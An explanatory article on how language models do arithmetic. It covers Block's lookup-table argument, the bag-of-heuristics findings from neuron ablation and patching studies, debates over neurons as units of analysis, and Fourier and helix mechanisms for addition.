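# Bags of heuristics, intermediate results and table lookup in neural networks

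## What separates a lookup table, a bag of heuristics and a composed computation?

A bag of heuristics is a set of simple rules whose contributions a system adds together to reach an answer. Each rule responds to one pattern in a problem and favours the answers that fit it. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use the phrase for a way of computing that falls between looking up a stored answer and working it out in steps. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, learn from examples. Their designers specify how they learn but not which method they end up using, so researchers have to investigate to find out. Philosophers of mind had already asked whether the method matters, and in particular whether a system that only looks up answers could count as thinking.

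The standard example for this question comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that takes the Turing test by table lookup. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a large, well-funded team lists every such conversation in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each turn. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

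The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the cleverness belongs to the people who wrote the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. On this view, one system could be fully intelligent and another not at all, even if they behaved identically and would have done so whatever the questions. Block claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour rule out intelligence. He doesn't require every mind to work the same way, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours.

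Block considers the objection that his lookup table would be too large to build. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the table needs (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. He also sketches a more practical hybrid, which combines a modest store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. (Someone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get a question about their father.) Block expected such tricks to save memory without making the machine any smarter. His argument therefore included something like a bag of heuristics from the start, and he grouped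 it with the lookup table. The resemblance is loose, because ELIZA ranked its key words and replied to the highest-ranking one, whereas the contributions in a bag of heuristics add up.

Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's inference in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes, counts against the machine. Still, Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), report a consensus among philosophers that such a system would not be intelligent, and say that many courses in the philosophy of artificial intelligence begin from psychologism.

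### What the machine lacks

Block says the machine lacks "richness" of processing, though he admits he cannot say much about what that is. He says a machine that got the same list of replies by cosmic accident, rather than from human authors, would be no more intelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

A more definite proposal is that a thinking system's internal states act on one another. Block mentions this in passing, thanking the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. On this view, intelligence may consist in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in certain ways because of changes in one another and in sensory input. The idea fits functionalism, the view that what makes a mental state the state it is are its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Chalmers gives the plainest version in *A Computational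 Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). Drawing on David Armstrong and David Lewis, he holds that the pattern of interaction between states defines properties such as belief and learning, though he treats conscious experience separately. He names Block's lookup tables as systems that may behave well without having a mind. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes a closely related theory in which thinking is a causal process of interacting representations. His paradigm of reasoning is a chain in which each conclusion becomes a basis for the next step, but he insists that people also think by imagining and simulating.

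By this criterion, thought requires internal states that causally interact in producing the output. An undated set of lecture notes, *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, illustrates the reason for it. A state counts as the belief that if A then B partly because, together with the belief that A, it tends to cause the belief that B. In Block's machine, the sentences "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining" might both appear in one conversation, followed by "So the match is off". But somebody wrote all three down in advance, and none of them has any effect on the others.

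Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets the criterion, as Chalmers's formal apparatus makes clear. A simple automaton is in one undivided state S at a time, and rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′) fix its next state and output for each input I. Another kind of automaton has a state with parts, [S¹, S², S³, …], and the new value of each part can depend on the old values of all the others. Every finite automaton of the second kind has an undivided counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, so the two can produce the same record of questions and answers. Finding out whether parts interact therefore requires looking inside the system, as Millière and Buckner recommend for language models. They treat "Blockhead", later writers' name for Block's machine, as a null hypothesis for evidence to refute. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because networks can memorise randomly assigned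 labels for millions of examples, where there is no principle to learn.

### One sum, three ways

A lookup table pairs each whole input with its output. For addition, it stores 63 under "36 + 27" and needs a separate entry for "36 + 28", because nothing in the first entry helps with the second. Covering every ordered pair of two-digit numbers takes 8,100 entries.

A bag of heuristics might contain a rule that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second in 7, and that adds a point to every answer ending in 3. Another responds when the first number lies between 35 and 39 and the second between 25 and 29, and favours everything from 60 to 68. A third responds to an odd number paired with an even one and favours odd answers. None of them settles the matter, but the total does:

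| Candidate answer | Ends in 3 | Lies in 60–68 | Is odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 61 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **63** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 73 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The rules can be applied in any order, and none uses the result of another, so there is no carrying. But the rule about last digits applies to 81 different pairs of two-digit numbers and would work on a pair that never came up in training, so the rules are not a list of sums either.

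The school method is a composed computation. Six and seven make 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 makes 6, and the answer is 63. The carried 1 is an intermediate state, meaning an internal state that stands for a partial result and later processing uses to reach the answer. If it had been 0, the same second step would have given 53.

A lookup table and a composed computation are the two ends of a range, with a bag of heuristics in the middle and no sharp borders between them. A heuristic that responds only to 36 + 27 is effectively a table entry, while one that responds to another heuristic's output resembles a step in a composed computation. One method can also contain another, as in column addition, which needs a small table of single-digit sums. A single network may use all three. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025)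 surveys evidence that language models recite fragments of their training text, exploit shallow correlations and also form compact general mechanisms. It concludes that the useful question is which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, not where language models as a class belong. For arithmetic, researchers have found mechanisms close to a bag of heuristics.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a series of tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or some digits, and the division can be odd. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 has a single token for 940 but splits 941 into 9 and 41. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to predicted next token. To write a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

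During a forward pass the network computes a great many numbers, its activations. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a learned code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, Attn and MLP are the two parts of the layer, and h′ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Each part adds to what is already there. If one sets aside a rescaling step between the parts, the stream at the end is simply the initial code plus everything that any layer has added to it.

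Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over a blend of their information in proportion to those weights. In a sum, attention can bring both numbers to the position where the answer has to appear. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), or feed-forward part, then works on each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each MLP neuron has a row of W₁, which sets the pattern in the stream that makes it fire, and a column of W₂, which is the fixed vector it adds to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. After the last layer, the network turns the final stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

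A neuron is thus well suited to implementing a heuristic, because it responds to a pattern and raises the logits of certain answers. The same design also allows computation in several steps. A neuron's output can add directly to the logits, or a later layer can take it as input and compute something different as a result. Neurons in the same layer can't use one another's outputs, so one neuron can change what another does only if the second is in a later layer.

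### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching a component off, or fixing it at its average value, to see what depended on it. A well-known example involves a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, which can predict C when given A B C A B. One head passes information about each token to the position after it, and a head in the next layer, called an induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed B last time. Barez and colleagues report that ablation experiments confirm the part induction heads play in such a model's use of earlier text. Ablation is less reliable in larger networks, which often have several redundant routes to the same answer, so removing a component that matters can still do little harm. Damage also doesn't show whether a network uses a bag of heuristics or a composed computation, because removing a part can make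 either one fail, though for different reasons. Without the last-digit rule, the bag above leaves 61, 63, 65 and 67 tied, and without the carry, column addition gives 53.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a run on another input. Researchers choose a measure M of the output, for instance the logit of 63 minus the logit of 53, and compute the difference that the replacement makes:

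effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Suppose a network carries, and an experimenter records its carry state on 36 + 21, where there is nothing to carry, and inserts it into a run on 36 + 27. The answer should change to 53, which is wrong for both sums but is what the school method gives when the carry is missing. Patching a bag of heuristics can also change the answer. Suppose the bag has a second last-digit rule, which responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 1, and which favours answers ending in 7. If both last-digit rules are given the activity they had on 36 + 21, where only the second responded, the answer becomes 67. A large effect therefore shows that a component matters, but not whether it works as a step or as a vote. The two differ in whether the effect runs through a later component that now behaves differently. Path patching, a refinement that replaces activity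 along a single connection between two components, can test this.

Neither technique usually explains a behaviour completely. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour. Some other mechanism may well produce the rest.

### Three meanings of "shortcut"

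The word "shortcut" is confusing in this literature because researchers use it for things that have little in common. A *shortcut feature* is a surface property that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, if 36 + 27 were the only training problem that began with 36, a network could get it right by answering 63 whenever a problem began with 36, but it would be wrong when any other number was added to 36.

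A *direct association* is a learned link from input to final answer that skips the intermediate state. A network trained often enough on (3 + 4) × 2 may output 14 without representing the 7. The answer is correct, but the link doesn't help with (3 + 5) × 2.

A *parallel shortcut* is an exact method that does in a few parallel layers what is usually done in many successive steps. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven successive additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs until one remains, takes three rounds and always gives the same sum. The pair totals are intermediate states, so a parallel shortcut can itself be a composed computation with fewer successive steps.

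## How do language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics?

A language model that completes "226 - 68 =" with 158 might have memorised that problem, or it might have learned something like column subtraction. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the four models they studied do neither. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, whose inner workings are open to researchers. They chose models with no extra training on arithmetic because they wanted to know what ordinary training on text produces.

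Every problem had exactly four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the answer had to fit into a single token as well, which allows answers up to about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. Division meant whole-number division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. A model therefore had to produce the complete answer in one forward pass, with no chance to write out any working or to build the answer digit by digit. The four models differ widely in how often they succeed:

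| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two weaker models' fairly good division scores are little evidence that they can divide, since the answer to half of the permitted division problems is 0. Nikankin and colleagues focused on Llama3-8B, which is good but not perfect at these problems, and found similar mechanisms in the other models.

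### Which parts of the model do the work?

The researchers began with activation patching. They ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activity of one attention head or one MLP layer from that run into a run on "226 - 68 =". If r is the right answer (158) and r′ is the answer to the other problem (38), their measure of the patch's effect is

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

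where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. The first term grows as the patch makes 38 likelier and the second as it makes 158 less likely. If the patch doubled the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 and cut that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3, E would be ½(1 + 2) = 1.5. They averaged E over 100 problems for each operator, using only problems that the model gets right.

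MLP layers matter more than attention heads, and the computation has three stages. The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's own position. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. Attention heads in the early and middle layers then copy this information to the position of the equals sign. Three heads are used for all four operators. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. The circuit worked as well as before when the researchers blocked attention into the positions these heads copy from, so each head carries information about only one token. The MLP layers in the second half of the network do the rest of the computation at the position of the equals sign.

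To check that this circuit was enough, they fixed every component outside it at its average value and computed what they call faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 whenever the model answers correctly. NL(M) is its value for the intact model, NL(c) is its value when only the circuit c is left intact, and NL(∅) is its value when every component is set to its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operators. Addition, subtraction and division needed six attention heads each, while multiplication needed 20 and still had the lowest score, 0.90.

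The score of 0.96 measures how close the right answer comes to having the top logit, not how often it has it. If NL(∅) were 0.5 and NL(c) were 0.98, F would be 0.96, but another token would outrank the right answer on at least some problems. The circuit at this stage also contains every MLP layer in full, so the score mainly shows that the model can do these problems without most of its attention heads. We can learn little from it about what happens inside the MLPs.

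The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations, for each layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. In those layers the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so the MLPs must produce the answer.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already proposed a way to read MLP neurons. They treat the pattern that makes a neuron fire as its key, kₙ, and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream as its value, vₙ. If aₙ is the neuron's activation and one leaves out constants, the layer's output is

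MLP(h) = Σₙ aₙvₙ, where aₙ = σ(h · kₙ)

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. In the Llama models, two sets of weights together determine each activation aₙ, but the activation still multiplies one fixed value.

This kind of "memory" resembles a lookup table, except that a key can match part of an input. Many keys match at once, to different degrees, and the layer adds up all their values. Nikankin and colleagues applied the idea to numbers. They expected keys to match numerical patterns and values to make answers that fit those patterns more likely.

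They first patched the neurons one at a time and found that few have much effect. For each operator, keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 later layers (3,200 neurons, about 1.5 per cent of the total) was enough for high faithfulness with all the others in those layers fixed at their averages. On average, two operators share only 54 per cent of the neurons that matter to either, so the researchers treated the model as having four arithmetic circuits.

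To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers recorded its activation for each pair of numbers and plotted the results on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. To see what it contributes, they used the logit lens, which converts a vector into the logits it would produce if the network sent it straight to the output. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires strongly on subtraction problems when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and its value raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It fires for 226 − 68, and it should also fire for 200 − 40 and 300 − 125. The neuron can do this with only a rough idea of the size of both numbers, without the exact difference. Fourier features are useful for neurons that respond to the answer's last digit, which can't be determined from rough sizes.

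Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a *direct heuristic* because it responds to both numbers together and raises the logits of suitable answers. An *indirect heuristic* responds to only one of the numbers, and its value usually encodes information for later layers instead of favouring sensible answers. One neuron in layer 16, for example, fires on additions that involve smaller numbers, but the number tokens it raises most are a jumble that includes 922, 169, 322 and 258. Such a neuron can't help directly, because knowing that 226 is even doesn't help determine whether 226 − 68 is 158 until that fact is combined with the fact that 68 is even too. Some of the rules in the bag must therefore work by affecting others, which doesn't quite fit the researchers' description of the whole as an "unordered combination".

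An invented example shows how the direct heuristics could settle on one answer. Suppose the neuron for 150 to 180 is active, along with one that favours answers ending in 8 and one that favours answers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both favour 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 also fits the third. As with 36 + 27, the neurons' contributions add up rather than ruling candidates out, so 158 would receive three contributions, while 155, 168 and 178 would each receive two. The model gives the right answer if the extra contribution outweighs any unevenness in the others.

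### Sorting 3,200 neurons into rules

By looking through the grids, the researchers identified five types of heuristic. These examples come from Llama3-8B, except the last, which only illustrates the definition:

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | Subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a given remainder | Subtractions with answers divisible by 8; raises 192, 384 and 288 |
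| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | Additions with a 6 in the answer's tens place; raises 164, 163 and 464 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | Subtractions such as 57 − 57; raises 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions with the answer 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared each neuron with each possible rule. It counted the problems that satisfy the rule, took the same number of problems from the top of the neuron's ranking, and measured the overlap between the two lists. The ranking was based on how much the neuron raised the right answer for direct heuristics, and on its activation alone for indirect ones. An overlap of at least 0.6 counted as a match. With numbers from 0 to 300, for example, 4,216 subtractions have answers from 150 to 180, so at least 2,530 of a neuron's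 top 4,216 problems must have answers in that range. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91 per cent matched at least one rule. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the other 9 per cent.

People wrote this list of rules, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the model. The categories are coarse. A neuron that fires when the second number lies between 105 and 205 is labelled "100 to 200" because that is the nearest interval on the list, and a neuron in layer 31 that mainly raises numbers in the 250s has three labels. The threshold is also stricter for some rules than for others. Problems with answers from 150 to 180 make up about a ninth or less of the valid subtractions, so an overlap of 0.6 is strong evidence of a match. But half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with only a mild preference for even numbers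 could reach 0.6. The 91 per cent figure shows that most of these neurons respond to something a person can name. The test of the names is whether they predict which problems the model will get wrong when the neurons are switched off.

### Switching the rules off

The researchers ran that test in two ways. First, for each heuristic, they took 100 problems that satisfy its condition and 100 that don't, all of which the model normally gets right, and set the heuristic's neurons to zero. If the labels were accurate, accuracy should fall more on the problems that satisfy the condition. For most heuristics it did, and accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent.

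This still leaves about two thirds of the answers correct. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on every problem that fits their label, and the model uses several kinds of heuristic on each problem, so it can still answer correctly after losing one kind. The second reason is consistent with a bag of heuristics, but by itself it could explain almost any weak result, so the other experiment is stronger evidence.

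In that experiment, the researchers used each problem's two numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of random neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. This happened in all four models, and in Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the labels predict which neurons a particular problem depends on. Like any ablation, though, it can't show whether the neurons' contributions merely add up or feed into one another.

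If the model does arithmetic with heuristics, they should also explain its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. But those neurons added slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer on the failed problems. A rule may be present but fail to fire on a problem it should cover, or it may add too little to the right answer's logit. The difference was small, though, and the researchers measured only the support for the right answer, while the model's output also depends on the support for wrong answers.

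### How the heuristics develop during training

The heuristics in the final model might have replaced an earlier mechanism, such as a store of memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues looked into this with Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. They examined copies taken every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000.

The heuristics built up gradually, with later versions having more of the final model's heuristic neurons, with the same labels. Earlier versions also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but these mattered less. The neurons that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at each point. Switching off the neurons that matched a given problem reduced accuracy at every stage, far more than switching off random heuristic neurons did. The researchers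 concluded that the bag of heuristics was the main mechanism throughout, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier one.

This has been shown only from step 23,000 of training, because the researchers didn't consider earlier versions good enough at arithmetic to study. The model could have memorised common problems before then and later stopped relying on memorisation. Pythia is also the second-weakest of the four models on average and gets only 4 per cent of subtractions right at the end of its training, so it may not be a reliable guide to how Llama3-8B learned to get 96 per cent right.

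### Symbols, words and Python

All of this evidence comes from bare four-token problems, and a model might use different mechanisms for "Sam had 226 apples and gave away 68". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format made a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 65 per cent in words and 97 per cent in Python. For Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, the figures were 21, 48 and 73 per cent.

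Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, separately for each of three formats, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the rankings, as expected if the formats share a core set of neurons and each adds some of its own. Removing the shared neurons severely hurt performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in those layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance when the researchers drew them from the top 100 to 500 per layer. These tests left attention and the earlier layers untouched, so the results apply to the last stage of the calculation, not to how the model extracts the numbers from a word problem.

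They also tried to repair calculations that the model got right in words or code but wrong in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90 per cent when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied more when they came from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

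Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. Their experiment supports the claim about the circuit better than the claim about the neurons' state. The copied neurons raise the logits of particular answers, and in the successful run they already favoured the right one, so copying them amounts to copying the answer. This shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in any format, but it doesn't explain why they were in the wrong state. The cause may lie in how the earlier layers handled the numbers.

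Their evidence that each neuron does the same job in every format is weaker. They applied Nikankin and colleagues' labels again in each format and checked how often a shared neuron received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three. This happened 54 per cent of the time for addition, but only 30.6 per cent on average across the four operators. A more forgiving measure takes the number of types a neuron has in both of two formats and divides it by the number it has in at least one of them. If a neuron counts as a range and a digit-pattern heuristic in symbols but only as a digit-pattern heuristic in Python, it scores 0.5. On this measure the average was 0.75, well above chance, so a neuron's role tends to change only slightly between formats. For addition, most labels describe the answer rather than the numbers being added, and the most common type is a digit pattern in the answer.

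Neither study shows what happens when a model splits numbers into tokens differently. Column addition works on separate digits, but these models receive 226 as a single token rather than as 2, 2 and 6. Nikankin and colleagues say that a model that processes one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions. Naganna and colleagues extend the finding to new kinds of text, but they chose Llama models because every number up to 999 is one token, so their work doesn't address this limitation.

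### Is a neuron the right thing to study?

Labels that vary with the format relate to an older doubt about whether single neurons have distinct functions at all. For several years, most researchers thought that they often didn't. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns of activity, so that a single neuron takes part in many. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity in terms of a larger set of features, and studied those features instead. If that view is right, a label such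 as "fires when the answer lies between 150 and 180" might describe only one of the things a neuron responds to.

More recent work has made this less of a worry. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders on a simple grammatical task, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, around 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely, which is about the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. The model is closely related to the one in the arithmetic study, and the result supports studying neurons there,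 though grammatical agreement is simpler than subtraction.

Nick Cammarata (2026) goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to popularise the cat-and-car example, now thinks that researchers misread the early evidence. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He attributes much of what looks like a random mixture to neurons extending their role in small steps during training. For example, one neuron that detected the sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

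Cammarata calls the 90 per cent figure a rough pointer, and it depends on what counts as a single job and how much attention one pays to weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more measured in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to his essay. They find that most neurons in another Qwen model have one dominant role but that some have several unrelated ones. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the part of the model they studied made its predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if individual neurons had clear labels, there would still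 be a great many to keep track of. The reply did not test the 90 per cent estimate itself.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, is the most useful of these studies for arithmetic because it examines what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. This connection is hard to see from the inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. Recalling a fact may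 therefore resemble subtraction in that many partial contributions produce a single answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds, at least for the direct heuristics. Their labels describe what neurons do on arithmetic problems, and a neuron that favours 150 to 180 there may well do something else in other kinds of text. This wouldn't undermine their account of arithmetic, because the ablations measured what the neurons contribute to arithmetic. Many of these neurons do seem fairly specialised, though. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons ruined a model's arithmetic but left many of its other abilities comparatively unaffected.

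## Do the separate heuristics add up to an algorithm?

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are more organized than the word "bag" suggests. Three of their five types sort numbers by size, remainder or digits, and a number's rough size and last digit together identify it. Suppose a bag had a rule for each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and enough range rules to place every sum to within a few units. It would add correctly every time, and its designer could prove it. Each rule would still be a heuristic, but most people would call the whole set a method of addition. It would also be a parallel shortcut, because it wouldn't carry digits column by column as the school method does.

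On this rival interpretation, rules such as "the sum ends in 5" are parts of a single algorithm, and they look like separate heuristics only because researchers examined them one neuron at a time. The first evidence for this interpretation came from networks much smaller than Llama3-8B.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, or (9 + 5) mod 12 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 instead of 12, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per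 cent, so by then it had learned something other than a table.

The method it had learned starts from Fourier features. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the points wind round the circle between 0 and 113. Adding b means rotating that point by a further angle wb. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the new point:

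cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On a twelve-hour clock, nine hours is a turn of 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer. Later researchers named this the Clock method.

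On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, an answer that is 8 too large lands very close to the right one on the first circle and scores 0.998, but it scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42 on the other four. If all five circles had equal weight, the wrong answer would total about 1.4 and the right one 5. The Clock method therefore ends as a bag of heuristics does, by adding separate contributions to each answer's logit. It differs in the step before, where the network computes a position for a + b and then uses it to score every candidate.

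The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights connecting the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Along each pattern, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss, a measure of error, fell to about a fifth of its original value. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since reported the same identities in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that does modular addition with pictures.

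### Helices in language models

The last digit of an ordinary sum wraps round as the hours do, though the sum itself doesn't. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the sums right, respectively. GPT-J and Pythia had done much worse in tests by Nikankin and colleagues, who used larger numbers and gave no instruction before the sum.

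The proposal is that these models represent a number a by nine values:

B(a) = [a, and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first value gives the number's size, and the other eight give its position on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, which gives the representation its name. The numbers 36 and 56 are at the same point on the circle of period 10, but they differ in size and are at different points on the circle of period 100.

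To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on sums such as 12 + 59, patched in the activity that 36 would have produced in place of 12, and measured how much the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rose. At the most effective layer, patching in the full activity, a vector of 4,096 values, raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 on average. A version rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best general-purpose statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result isn't due to the helix formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

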